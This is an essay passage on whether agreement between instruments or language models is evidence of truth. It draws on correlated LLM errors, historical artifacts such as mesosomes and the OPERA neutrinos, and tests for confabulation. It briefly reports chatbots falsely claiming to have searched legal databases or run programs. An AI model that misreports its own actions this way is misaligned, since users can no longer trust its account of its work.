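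Schupbach objects that scientists often treat experiments as usefully different even though their failures are not independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains from pollen jiggling in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation as causes, and found the same motion with pollen from other plants. He then tried powdered minerals, and they jiggled too. The pollen and mineral experiments fail Wimsatt's condition, since both used water and much the same apparatus, and anything misleading about these would probably have affected both results. But the minerals were what Brown needed, because they ruled out life as the cause of the motion.

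Schupbach therefore proposes instead that a new method adds support if its result can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and each change eliminated another possible cause of the motion. This condition is easier to apply than Wimsatt's because people can usually name the rival explanation that worries them and ask whether the new method could rule it out, whereas nobody can show that two methods share no possible cause of failure.

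Checking a reading with a different device is not enough if both devices share a source of error. The five pulse oximeters that Martin and colleagues tested shared an error related to skin tone. A nurse who tries two models on one patient and gets 95% both times has ruled out a broken sensor but not an error due to pigment. A blood sample from an artery would rule that out as well. Regnault's test of comparability could also miss an error that the instruments shared.

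### What agreement between two models is worth

A user might put the same question to two chatbots and believe the answer if they agree. In an example with invented numbers, suppose each model answers 80% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, and every question has four equally likely wrong options. If the models' errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, and they choose the same wrong option in a quarter of those cases, or 1% of all questions. If instead both are wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer for 7.2% of all questions.

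| Result | Independent errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only one right | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1% | 7.2% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3% | 4.8% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98.5% | 91% |

With independent errors, the models agree on 65% of questions, and 0.64 / 0.65 = 98.5% of the agreed answers are right. With related errors, they agree on 79.2%, and 0.72 / 0.792 = 91% of the agreed answers are right. An agreed answer is about six times as likely to be wrong when the errors are related, even though the models agree more often.

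Checking with a second model is still worthwhile in this example, since an agreed answer is right 91% of the time, compared with 80% for a single model's answer. Disagreement is even more useful because it gives the user good reason to look the answer up: when the models with related errors disagree, each is right only 38% of the time (0.08 / 0.208).

### How often models make the same mistake

The 60% in the example matches a real measurement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. They counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because any two accurate models will agree on many right answers. On average, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another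 set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

A Google model and one from a company called Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they chose the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Using one to check the other would in effect have meant asking the same model twice.

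Kim and colleagues found that models made more of the same mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. They started from a formula that other researchers had used to compare image classifiers:

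*κ* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, should be both right or both wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. If they are both right or both wrong on 91%, *κ* is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version of *κ* also uses the models' probabilities and treats different wrong answers as disagreement. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

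Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. When a key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer appear to make the same mistake. In an invented example, two strong models both get four questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on two of them. The key is wrong on two other questions, which both models answer correctly. The researcher will count six shared errors with matching answers on four, or 67%, although the true figure is 50%. Weaker models make more real errors, so a few faulty keys distort their agreement rate less.

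Later studies also found correlated errors in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two replies is better. Among the most capable models, the errors of judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between these leading models and weaker open models was only 0.07. A weaker model may therefore be a more independent check on a strong one than a rival company's best model, but it also makes more mistakes. In the study, panels whose judges were more independent did not always vote more accurately.

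### Panels of models

Adding more models helps less than people might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation *r* between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as *k* related ones:

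*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Even an unlimited number of such models would count as only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right. That is far higher than the panel's overall accuracy, so unanimity is some evidence that an answer is right, but a user who assumed the models erred independently would have expected almost no errors. Some of the errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

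A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but when models failed they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Agreement among models can also make their answers look more reliable than they are. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified what had gone wrong for pupils in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was between 0.76 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts was only 0.52 to 0.60.

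Agreement is better evidence on some subjects than on others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. Slips in a calculation can lead to many different wrong numbers, so two models seldom produce the same one. The six failures had common causes. In one, all four models gave the energy needed to form a compound as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key expressed the same quantity per gram, so the question may have been at fault.

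### Where the common mistakes come from

Two language models from rival companies differ less than an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope do. The companies collect much of their training text from the same websites, books and encyclopedias. If most pages about Lagos repeat an old population figure, training will push both models toward it.

Most developers also pre-train and post-train their models in similar ways. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary results suggest that using a different architecture may not be enough to make models' errors differ.

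Developers also sometimes train one model on another's output. Suppose a company trains a small model to imitate a million answers written by a larger one. The small model will learn some of the larger one's mistakes, and a user who compares the two will find that they agree on those mistakes. Chatbot text also gets onto the web, where other developers may collect it for training.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these causes contributes, because most developers keep their training data secret. Some questions are also misleading, so people might choose the same wrong option as the models. Kohli tested this explanation by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them. On the main set of questions, this accounted for only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. Finer grouping raised the share but left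 at least two-thirds of the gap unexplained on every set. The test doesn't rule out the explanation, because a question that people find easy may still mislead models.

Models also give similar replies to requests that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies from each model to each request. They compared the replies using a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Jiang and colleagues suggest overlapping data and training on synthetic text as possible causes.

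Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that replies to the same request are bound to resemble one another. When they compared pairs of replies that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of their similarity. But neither team collected replies from people, who may also be repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models and confirmed that one idea can dominate, since 80.5% of the models' 750 metaphors compared time to a river.

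These metaphors suggest a problem for anyone who relies on agreement to detect confabulation, even though the metaphors aren't mistakes. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement showed that it was guessing. Two models guessing independently would give the same date only about once in 365 times, so a match for an obscure person suggests that both learned the date somewhere. The match is weaker evidence if models tend to make the same guesses. Even if both learned the date, they may have learned it from the same mistaken page.

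Schupbach's condition helps show what a second model can contribute. The second model's agreement can rule out an unlucky random draw or a peculiarity of one company's post-training, but it does much less to rule out a mistake in text that both companies trained on. To rule that out, the user needs a check that doesn't depend on that text, such as the person's birth certificate.

### Asking one model many times

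Researchers can also put a question to one model many times, sampling a new chain of reasoning each time, and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that this improved accuracy. But the method tests the repeatability of the model's answers, not their robustness. All the answers come from the same weights, so any false belief learned from the training text can affect every one of them.

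Voting helps because it removes random variation. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving the right answer to each of 80 questions. On another 20 questions its chance is only 20%, and it otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. If it answers each question once, it will get about 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 right. If it answers each question 101 times and the most common answer wins, it will get almost exactly 80 right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the rest are split among many wrong answers.

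On the other 20 questions, voting makes the model less accurate. A single reply is right one time in five, but the majority vote is almost always wrong because about 80% of the replies make the same mistake. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that, in practice, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single reply on hard questions.

People have a weaker version of the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites psychologists' finding that averaging several estimates from one person helps, but less than averaging estimates from different people.

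## Telling real results from artifacts

Sometimes only one kind of instrument can detect something, so scientists can't check the result with an independent one. A chatbot's user may similarly have only another chatbot to compare an answer with. Scientists in this position have other ways to judge whether a result is real or an artifact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists the strategies that the philosopher Allan Franklin collected from the history of physics. It adds them to Hacking's two strategies of intervening in what one observes and confirming it with a different instrument.

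| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Known signals | A new spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths in light, should show the familiar lines of hydrogen. |
| Known artifacts | A chemist who mixes a substance with oil to record its spectrum should see the oil's spectrum too. |
| Eliminating other explanations | Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings ruled out faulty data transmission, lightning and dust. |
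| Intervention | Someone who stains a cell should see it change color under the microscope. |
| Patterns in the results | Galileo's telescope might have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that moved like a small planetary system. |
| Theory of the object | Two experiments put the mass of the W particle at 81 and 80 units, close to the 82 that theory predicted. |
| Theory of the instrument | The electron microscope works according to well-tested physics. |
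| Statistics | A bump on a graph counts as a new particle only if chance would rarely produce one so large. |

The statistical threshold for accepting a result depends on how many places people look. In the 1960s, particle physicists usually accepted a bump that stood three standard deviations above the background, which chance produces in 0.27% of places. They later required four standard deviations (0.0064%), because they were plotting so many graphs each year that some three-deviation bumps were bound to appear by chance. In 10,000 places with no new particle, physicists would accept about 27 false bumps under the old threshold and fewer than one under the new one.

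None of these strategies guarantees that a result is correct, and physicists use as many as they conveniently can.

### The mesosome

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists usually preserved bacteria with chemicals such as osmium tetroxide before slicing them for the electron microscope. They saw folded membranes inside some of the sliced bacteria and named the membranes mesosomes. Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* that one researcher took them for the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in larger cells. Another suggested that mesosomes attached a bacterium's DNA to its membrane and divided in two to pull the copies of the DNA apart.

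Around 1967, Nanninga began to study bacteria by freeze-fracturing. He froze living cells, broke them open in a vacuum and made metal casts of the broken surfaces. He found no mesosomes in these cells, but mesosomes appeared when he treated cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them.

He needed both observations because freeze-fracturing was new and researchers disagreed about which surfaces the casts showed. If he had looked only at untreated cells, a defender of mesosomes could have said that the technique missed them. But the technique did show them in the treated cells. Since the chemical was the difference between the two preparations, it had probably produced the mesosomes.

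Nanninga met disbelief and sometimes hostility at conferences. In 1971 he understated his view in print, writing only that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions about mesosomes in chemically treated cells. Other experiments supported him. Higgins, Tsien and Daneo-Moore (1976), in *Organization of mesosomes in fixed and unfixed cells*, added another preservative, glutaraldehyde, and saw mesosomes increasingly often as it linked the cells' proteins together. Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983), in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, examined frozen slices without chemically preserving, staining or drying them, and confirmed that mesosomes were artifacts. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, dates the retraction of the discovery to the late 1970s and early 1980s.

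The historian Nicolas Rasmussen used this episode to argue against robustness. *Defending Robustness* (1994) recounts his point that for 15 years microscopists had interpreted specimens prepared by various techniques as evidence for mesosomes. But techniques that differ in many ways can still share a chemical preservative. By Schupbach's condition, their agreement then does nothing to rule out the preservative as the cause of the apparent mesosomes.

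Researchers have since found membrane folds in bacteria that were not chemically preserved. In *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026) rapidly froze whole cells and found mesosome-like folds in about 35% of them. They argue that the folds are real because they looked alike in independent cultures, because others had seen similar folds in related work, and because freezing avoids the chemicals that caused the old artifacts. The last argument is the strongest. Looking alike in independent cultures is weaker evidence, because Afonso and colleagues prepared all their cultures the same way, and the old mesosomes were also highly reproducible when everyone did that. Even if the new folds are real, they are in a different kind of bacterium and don't show that the structures Nanninga doubted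 were real.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists in the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. These traveled from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, about 730 kilometers away. Light would take 2.4 thousandths of a second to make the trip, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner.

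The effect was about six times its stated uncertainty, so chance was not a plausible explanation. Most physicists still suspected an error because the effect conflicted with the theory of relativity, and the collaboration asked others to help look for it. One possible source was the length of the pulses that produced the neutrinos. Each pulse lasted far longer than 60 billionths of a second, so the physicists had to estimate statistically when the neutrinos had set out. They repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses and got the same result. This ruled out the long pulses as the cause, but not a fault present in both measurements.

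Early in 2012 the physicists found such a fault in the optical cable that carried the time signal from GPS satellites to the detector's main clock. The cable's connector was loose, so the signal registered late, the clock ran behind, and each neutrino's recorded arrival time was too early. The physicists also found that the clock ran at slightly the wrong rate, which had hidden part of the error.

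A known signal helped the physicists confirm the timing faults. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes crossed both OPERA and another detector in the same laboratory, and the difference between the two recorded times should have stayed constant, but it had shifted during the neutrino measurements. Once the physicists corrected for the faults, the neutrinos no longer appeared to travel faster than light, and other detectors in the laboratory gave the same result.

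OPERA's physicists carefully listed their uncertainties, but the list left out a loose cable they hadn't yet found. Ruling out explanations one at a time has the same weakness, because the correct explanation may not be among those considered.

### Weber's detector and the experimenters' regress

OPERA's physicists knew how a working clock should behave. The physicist Joseph Weber had a harder problem when he claimed to have detected gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time, because nobody had observed them before. Six other experiments failed to find them.

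In 1985 the sociologist Harry Collins used this dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenters' regress. A correct result is one that a good detector produces, and a good detector is one that produces correct results. If gravitational waves were reaching the Earth, Weber's detector was good and the other six were bad, and if they weren't, the reverse was true. But to find out whether the waves were reaching the Earth, physicists would have needed a good detector. Collins concluded that scientists escape this circle by negotiation, which depends on their careers and interests, among other things, and not by applying criteria of good evidence.

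Weber's critics had tried to calibrate their detectors with a surrogate signal, a known signal that stands in for the unknown one. They put acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Weber couldn't detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. Collins replied that this gives no independent reason to consider a detector reliable, because a pulse that a physicist puts into the apparatus is not a gravitational wave.

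Franklin argues that the physicists nevertheless made a reasoned judgment. The critics had exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They had also analyzed their own data by Weber's preferred method, in case theirs was hiding the waves, and still found nothing. Weber admitted a programming error that had created false matches between his two detectors. He had also reported matches between data that the detectors had recorded four hours apart.

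The surrogate signal breaks the circle because physicists can tell whether a detector registers a pulse without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. Collins is right that passing this test doesn't prove that a detector would respond to a real wave. Failing it is more informative, since a method that misses a known pulse provides poor evidence of an unknown one. Rasmussen thought the mesosome research was circular in the same way, but Nanninga had a comparable test. He could see mesosomes in treated cells after freeze-fracturing them, so the method could reveal mesosomes regardless of what anyone believed about untreated cells.

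### Why confabulations look like good results

A fault in a laboratory instrument usually has nothing to do with what a correct result would look like. The loose cable at Gran Sasso shifted the arrival times by the same amount regardless of how believable the result would be to physicists. Training, however, adjusts a language model to produce text that resembles what people write, including their correct statements. A made-up court case therefore has believable parties, a suitable court and a properly formatted citation.

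Looking for patterns in the results loses most of its value when the results come from a chatbot. Galileo could trust the spots he saw through his telescope because they moved in an orderly way, like moons, and no flaw in a lens would make them do that. Order in a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that it is true, because the model learned from orderly answers and can produce the order without the facts.

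Agreement with theory is also weaker evidence when the answer comes from an AI model. The two experiments on the W particle could have given any mass, so their closeness to the predicted 82 was evidence that the results were real. A model that had read the prediction could output 82 even if nobody had ever done an experiment. Disagreement with a well-supported theory is still good reason to doubt a model's answer, as it was for the neutrino result.

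### Known answers, blanks and planted mistakes

Testing an instrument with a known signal also works well for AI. Testers can ask a chatbot questions whose answers they already know. The questions should resemble those users will ask, and the model should be unlikely to have memorized the answers. Users can do this on a small scale with obscure facts about their own town or trade, much as Adam Kalai did with his birthday. But a handful of questions can miss a moderate error rate. A chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time would still answer 20 questions in a row correctly about once in 20 tries.

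A chemist also runs a blank, a sample of pure water, through an analyzer. If the analyzer reports glucose, the glucose is an artifact. The equivalent test for a chatbot is a question about a person or paper that the tester has invented. The correct response is that it can't find any such person or paper.

As with the blood-group test, how far a result can be trusted depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a chatbot describes 80% of the real papers it is asked about, but also describes 15% of invented ones as if they were real (hypothetical figures). If a student asks it about references from another chatbot, and half of those references are invented, a paper it describes has only a 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.075) = 84% chance of existing. The lawyers who asked ChatGPT to confirm cases it had given them were in a similar position.

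The tester has to make sure that an invented name in a blank doesn't belong to a real person. She should also mix in obscure real papers, because a chatbot that denied the existence of everything unfamiliar would pass a test made only of blanks. A chatbot can also correctly recognize a real paper but make up its findings, and blanks don't test for that error.

The strategy of reproducing known artifacts can also be used to test summaries. The chemist expects to see the oil's spectrum and worries if it is missing. Similarly, a tester can plant a mistake in a report, such as a wrong meeting date, and ask for a summary that includes the date. A faithful summary gives the wrong date, perhaps with a warning. If the summary gives the right date without comment, the model drew on something other than the report, and it might also replace a correct statement in the report with an error from its training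 text.

### Changing the evidence

An engineer can test whether a chatbot is using a carbon dioxide sensor by changing the reading in the prompt. The same test works for documents. Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot her lease and asks how much notice she must give, and it answers "30 days". She can change the figure in the lease to 45 and ask again in a fresh conversation. If the answer is still 30, it didn't come from the lease.

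The new notice period has to differ from what the model would answer without reading the lease. Thirty days is common in leases, so the original answer would have looked right even if the model had ignored the document. The new figure should also be believable, since a chatbot might reasonably question a notice period of 900 days. Deleting the clause combines an intervention with a blank, and a chatbot that still answers "30 days" has made up a term of the lease. She could also change an irrelevant detail, such as the color of the front door, which should not affect the answer.

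These tests show whether the answer depends on the document, but not whether the document is right or whether the chatbot has interpreted every exception in it correctly. They are also little help when a model answers from its weights. A user can't edit the training text about Lagos and retrain the model, which would be the equivalent of leaving out the osmium tetroxide.

A user can rule out an unlucky random draw by asking the model again, and sycophancy by leaving out her own opinion, but she can't rule out a mistake the model has learned.

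### Semantic entropy

DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday showed that it was guessing. Semantic entropy turns this kind of disagreement into a number.

Researchers first put the same question to the model several times, say ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. They then group the answers by meaning. Usually another language model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the researchers take the share *p* of answers in each group and calculate

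*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over the groups. If all ten answers mean the same, *H* is zero. Suppose instead that the question is when an obscure engineer was born, and that four answers give one year, three another, two a third and one a fourth. With natural logarithms, *H* is about 1.28. Ten different years would give the maximum, 2.30.

Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers that all name Canberra would have an entropy of 2.30, as high as for ten different capitals.

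To use the number as a warning, researchers choose a threshold on questions with known answers and flag anything above it. This can produce false alarms when a question has several correct answers. For example, someone who asks for the name of a French river may get the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône on different tries. Mistakes by the model that compares the answers can also change the groups, and so the result.

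Like a majority vote among one model's answers, the method misses any error the model makes consistently. If all ten answers give the same wrong birth year for the engineer, the semantic entropy is zero, just as OPERA's repeated run did not reveal the loose cable.

### Checks outside the model

Some checks don't depend on how the model produced its answer. When a chatbot cites a court case, the user can look it up in a legal database. She has to confirm that the case exists, that the court decided what the chatbot claims, and that no later court has overruled it. The two fined lawyers would have caught their error at the first step. Opening a source takes a few minutes and works equally well on random confabulations and on mistakes that every model makes.

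Running a program is a similar check on a calculation. If a chatbot gives the total of 500 invoices, the user can have it write a program and run it on the invoices. The computer then does the adding, so the total it produces isn't confabulated. The program may still be wrong, for instance by counting refunds as payments. The user can apply the strategy of known signals by testing it on five invoices she has added up herself. She should also look at the computer's recorded output, since a chatbot can falsely claim to have run a program, just as ChatGPT claimed to have searched legal databases.

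Mathematics allows an even stricter check. People can write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language using a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results it has already accepted. It rejects an invalid argument, however convincing the argument looks to a reader. An author can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", which makes the gap visible to readers. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the formal proofs contained no such gaps.

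OpenAI's much larger release in October 2026 was more mixed. It contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, citing a company representative, that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations.

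These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that can't be taken as the error rate because most of the manuscripts had received little outside scrutiny. The number of attempts also matters, as it did for bumps on graphs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 3% of the rest (invented figures). Then 111 of its 411 convincing proofs are wrong, or 27%. A reader who saw only the published proofs might expect about 3% to be wrong. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, so readers can take this into account. A proof checker would reject all 111 wrong proofs if the formal theorems matched the problems.

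If someone translating a theorem into Lean includes two assumptions that contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to nothing. People must therefore read the definitions and the theorem, but they don't need to check every line of the proof. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or interesting.

Mathematicians need other evidence for manuscripts without a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the release. Its output described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". This is a reason to check that result more closely, but it is weak evidence that the result is false, because models can confabulate objections as easily as proofs. Expert readers are a better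 check, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged, about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without them. But when the mathematician's senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems, he found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

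## Whether trust in an instrument requires a theory of it

Physicists trust electron microscopes partly because well-tested physics explains how they form images. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model arrives at an answer. How much this should reduce trust in the answer depends on what people need to know about an instrument to be justified in trusting it. People have often trusted instruments that nobody could explain.

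### Instruments that came before their theories

Alchemists used litmus to test for acids for centuries before chemists knew about pH. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) gives this example and two others. Scientists long relied on mercury thermometers because they had observed that the mercury's expansion precisely tracked temperature. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how their lenses magnified, but Galileo kept improving his telescopes.

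Somebody who knew no optics could test a telescope by reading a distant inscription through it and then walking over to check. A few dozen successes would give her good reason to believe what the telescope showed of other buildings. Observations of Jupiter were harder to test because nobody could go there. According to Mètode's *Galileo and the Telescope*, Galileo's contemporaries had understandable doubts, since optics was a standard example of how the senses mislead people.

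Galileo may have had more theory than this suggests. Duede cites Zik and Hon's *History of science and science combined* (2017) for Galileo's steady improvements to the telescope, but they describe the view that he worked by trial and error without theory as only the traditional account. In other work they used replicas that magnify 14 and 21 times to reconstruct what he knew. Big Think's *Galileo's Secret Theory of Optics* reports their conclusion that he had developed a new theory of optics and kept it secret. If so, it was his readers, rather than Galileo, who trusted the telescope without a theory. Hacking similarly holds that people need theory to build a microscope, but that biologists can use one while knowing very little optics, because practice teaches them which features of the image to ignore.

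### What a theory adds

Even calibrating a mercury thermometer takes a little theory. Giordani and Mari explain in *A structural model of direct measurement* that a technician can calibrate one using only a few known temperatures if, and only if, she assumes that an equation of a certain form relates the mercury's position to the temperature. Without any such assumption, she could infer nothing about 25 °C from the marks she recorded at 20 and 30 °C.

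Giordani and Mari argue that a black-box model can't explain why people trust measurements. They want to look inside the measurement process, because this shows where the uncertainty comes from and how much each source matters. Tal's view of calibration as modeling leads to the same conclusion.

Suppose the technician calibrated the thermometer with the whole column of mercury in the bath, but a colleague uses it with part of the column sticking out. The exposed mercury is cooler and expands less, so the thermometer reads too low. Mercury in glass expands by about 0.016% per degree. If 50 degrees of the scale stick out of a 100 °C bath into a room at 25 °C, the error is about 50 × 75 × 0.00016 = 0.6 °C. Someone who understands the mechanism can correct for this, and also knows that the thermometer won't work below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes.

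Experiments could have taught her both things, but only if she had thought to try different depths. Testing can partly replace theory. The less people understand an instrument, the more they have to test it, and the less they can conclude about conditions they haven't tried.

### Why a trained network is an awkward case

Duede writes about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers of adjustable weights. Language models are trained this way, but he is mainly concerned with models that scientists use to classify and predict. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but argues that none of the familiar justifications explains why.

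One familiar justification for trust is a track record. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody has access to all the failed attempts. A particular model's record consists of its results on test data not used in training. Duede thinks this is insufficient because real situations include too many kinds of rare case for a test to cover. Training can also produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification.

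Suppose 1,000 kinds of unusual question each make up one question in 100,000, or 1% of all questions together (all these numbers are invented). A random test of 10,000 questions will include only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. Two models score 99%. One makes its mistakes evenly across all questions, while the other gets every unusual question wrong and everything else right. If unusual questions become ten times as common, the model with evenly spread mistakes will still be right 99% of the time, but the other will be right only 90% of the time.

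A track record is still useful despite this argument. Duede worries about data whose variance is undefined, but an answer that testers mark as 1 or 0 has a variance of at most 1/4. A random sample of real questions will therefore give a good estimate of the share of right answers, however strange the rare questions are. So the hospital could estimate its chatbot's error rate from 200 replies without understanding the chatbot. But it couldn't learn from the sample how bad the rarest errors are, or what would happen if patients began to ask about other things.

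People have a different reason to believe a Geiger counter, which detects radiation. Its tube contains a gas with a voltage across it. When radiation knocks an electron out of a gas atom, the voltage drives the electron into other atoms, freeing more electrons until there is enough charge to register. Duede calls such instruments physically mediated, because a causal process connects the thing measured to the reading. Somebody has to establish the conditions under which the process works, and within those conditions, he writes, the result is "out of our hands". Users need good reason to believe that the process is reliable, but they don't have to know the principles behind it.

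A trained network also runs on a physical machine, but Duede holds that the machine isn't what would make it reliable. The network is a mathematical function whose output a person could in principle calculate by hand, so the function is what needs justifying.

Duede calls an instrument theoretically mediated when it carries out a procedure that people designed from known principles. His main example is computer simulation. To predict how a double pendulum will swing, a program divides time into short steps and calculates the pendulum's position after each one. Mathematicians know why this works and how the error shrinks as the steps get shorter.

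A long simulation has too many steps for anyone to check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person who doesn't know everything relevant to whether to believe its result. Durán and Formanek (2018) explain in *Grounds for trust* that having that knowledge would require access to every step of the justification and enough time to check them all. Duede replies that a simulation isn't opaque in a way that matters, since anyone can examine the principles behind its steps.

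People can read a neural network's weights and know the arithmetic it performs, but they don't know the principles it works by. A language model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion operations for each token. Checking one operation a second would take over 4,000 years for a single token, and would confirm only that the computer multiplied and added correctly. The checker still wouldn't know what general rule the weights implement or when that rule fails, because the weights came from training and nobody chose them.

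Duede also considers treating the network as an expert. A physicist can believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the proof, but this works only if somebody has examined the proof itself. If a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them. Researchers can estimate how an output would change if the input changed, but they have to guess at the reason. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even such approximate explanations can make doctors who use AI more accurate. Duede agrees that these methods are promising, and concludes that they belong to a new kind of justification, in which scientists study the model by observation and experiment, much as they study nature.

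Duede's paper came out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the argument about experts now needs a qualification. When a language model outputs a proof, a mathematician can examine the proof regardless of what produced it. Duede himself says that opacity doesn't matter when people can verify an output independently. The problem remains for a bare answer, such as a population or a diagnosis, that the user has no other way to check.

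### What the telescope had

The early telescope suggests that a stable causal process can take the place of a theory of the instrument. The mesosomes are a reason for caution, because osmium tetroxide produced these artifacts by a stable causal process too. Stability gives people reason to expect that an instrument will keep behaving as it did in its tests, but they still need the tests to find out whether it shows them the object.

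A network can be just as stable, if a company keeps its weights, settings and software fixed. Some networks also have a causal link to the object. A program that looks for disease in photographs of the retina receives an image made by light from an eye, and damage to the eye can change the program's output. Duede does not count networks as physically mediated instruments, on the grounds that no direct causal connection with the world produces their output. This seems too strict for the retina program, though it fits a language model that answers a question about Lagos from its weights.

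A more important difference is that a lens bends light from a tower and light from Jupiter in the same way, so testing it on towers is evidence of how it will work on Jupiter. A language model also uses the same weights for every question, but it may process two questions very differently even if they look alike to a person. Fifty right answers about European capitals are therefore weaker evidence about its answers on African capitals than the tower tests are about Jupiter. Testers can make up for this with more tests if the task is narrow enough, as when a company uses the model only to sort letters.

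### Computational reliabilism

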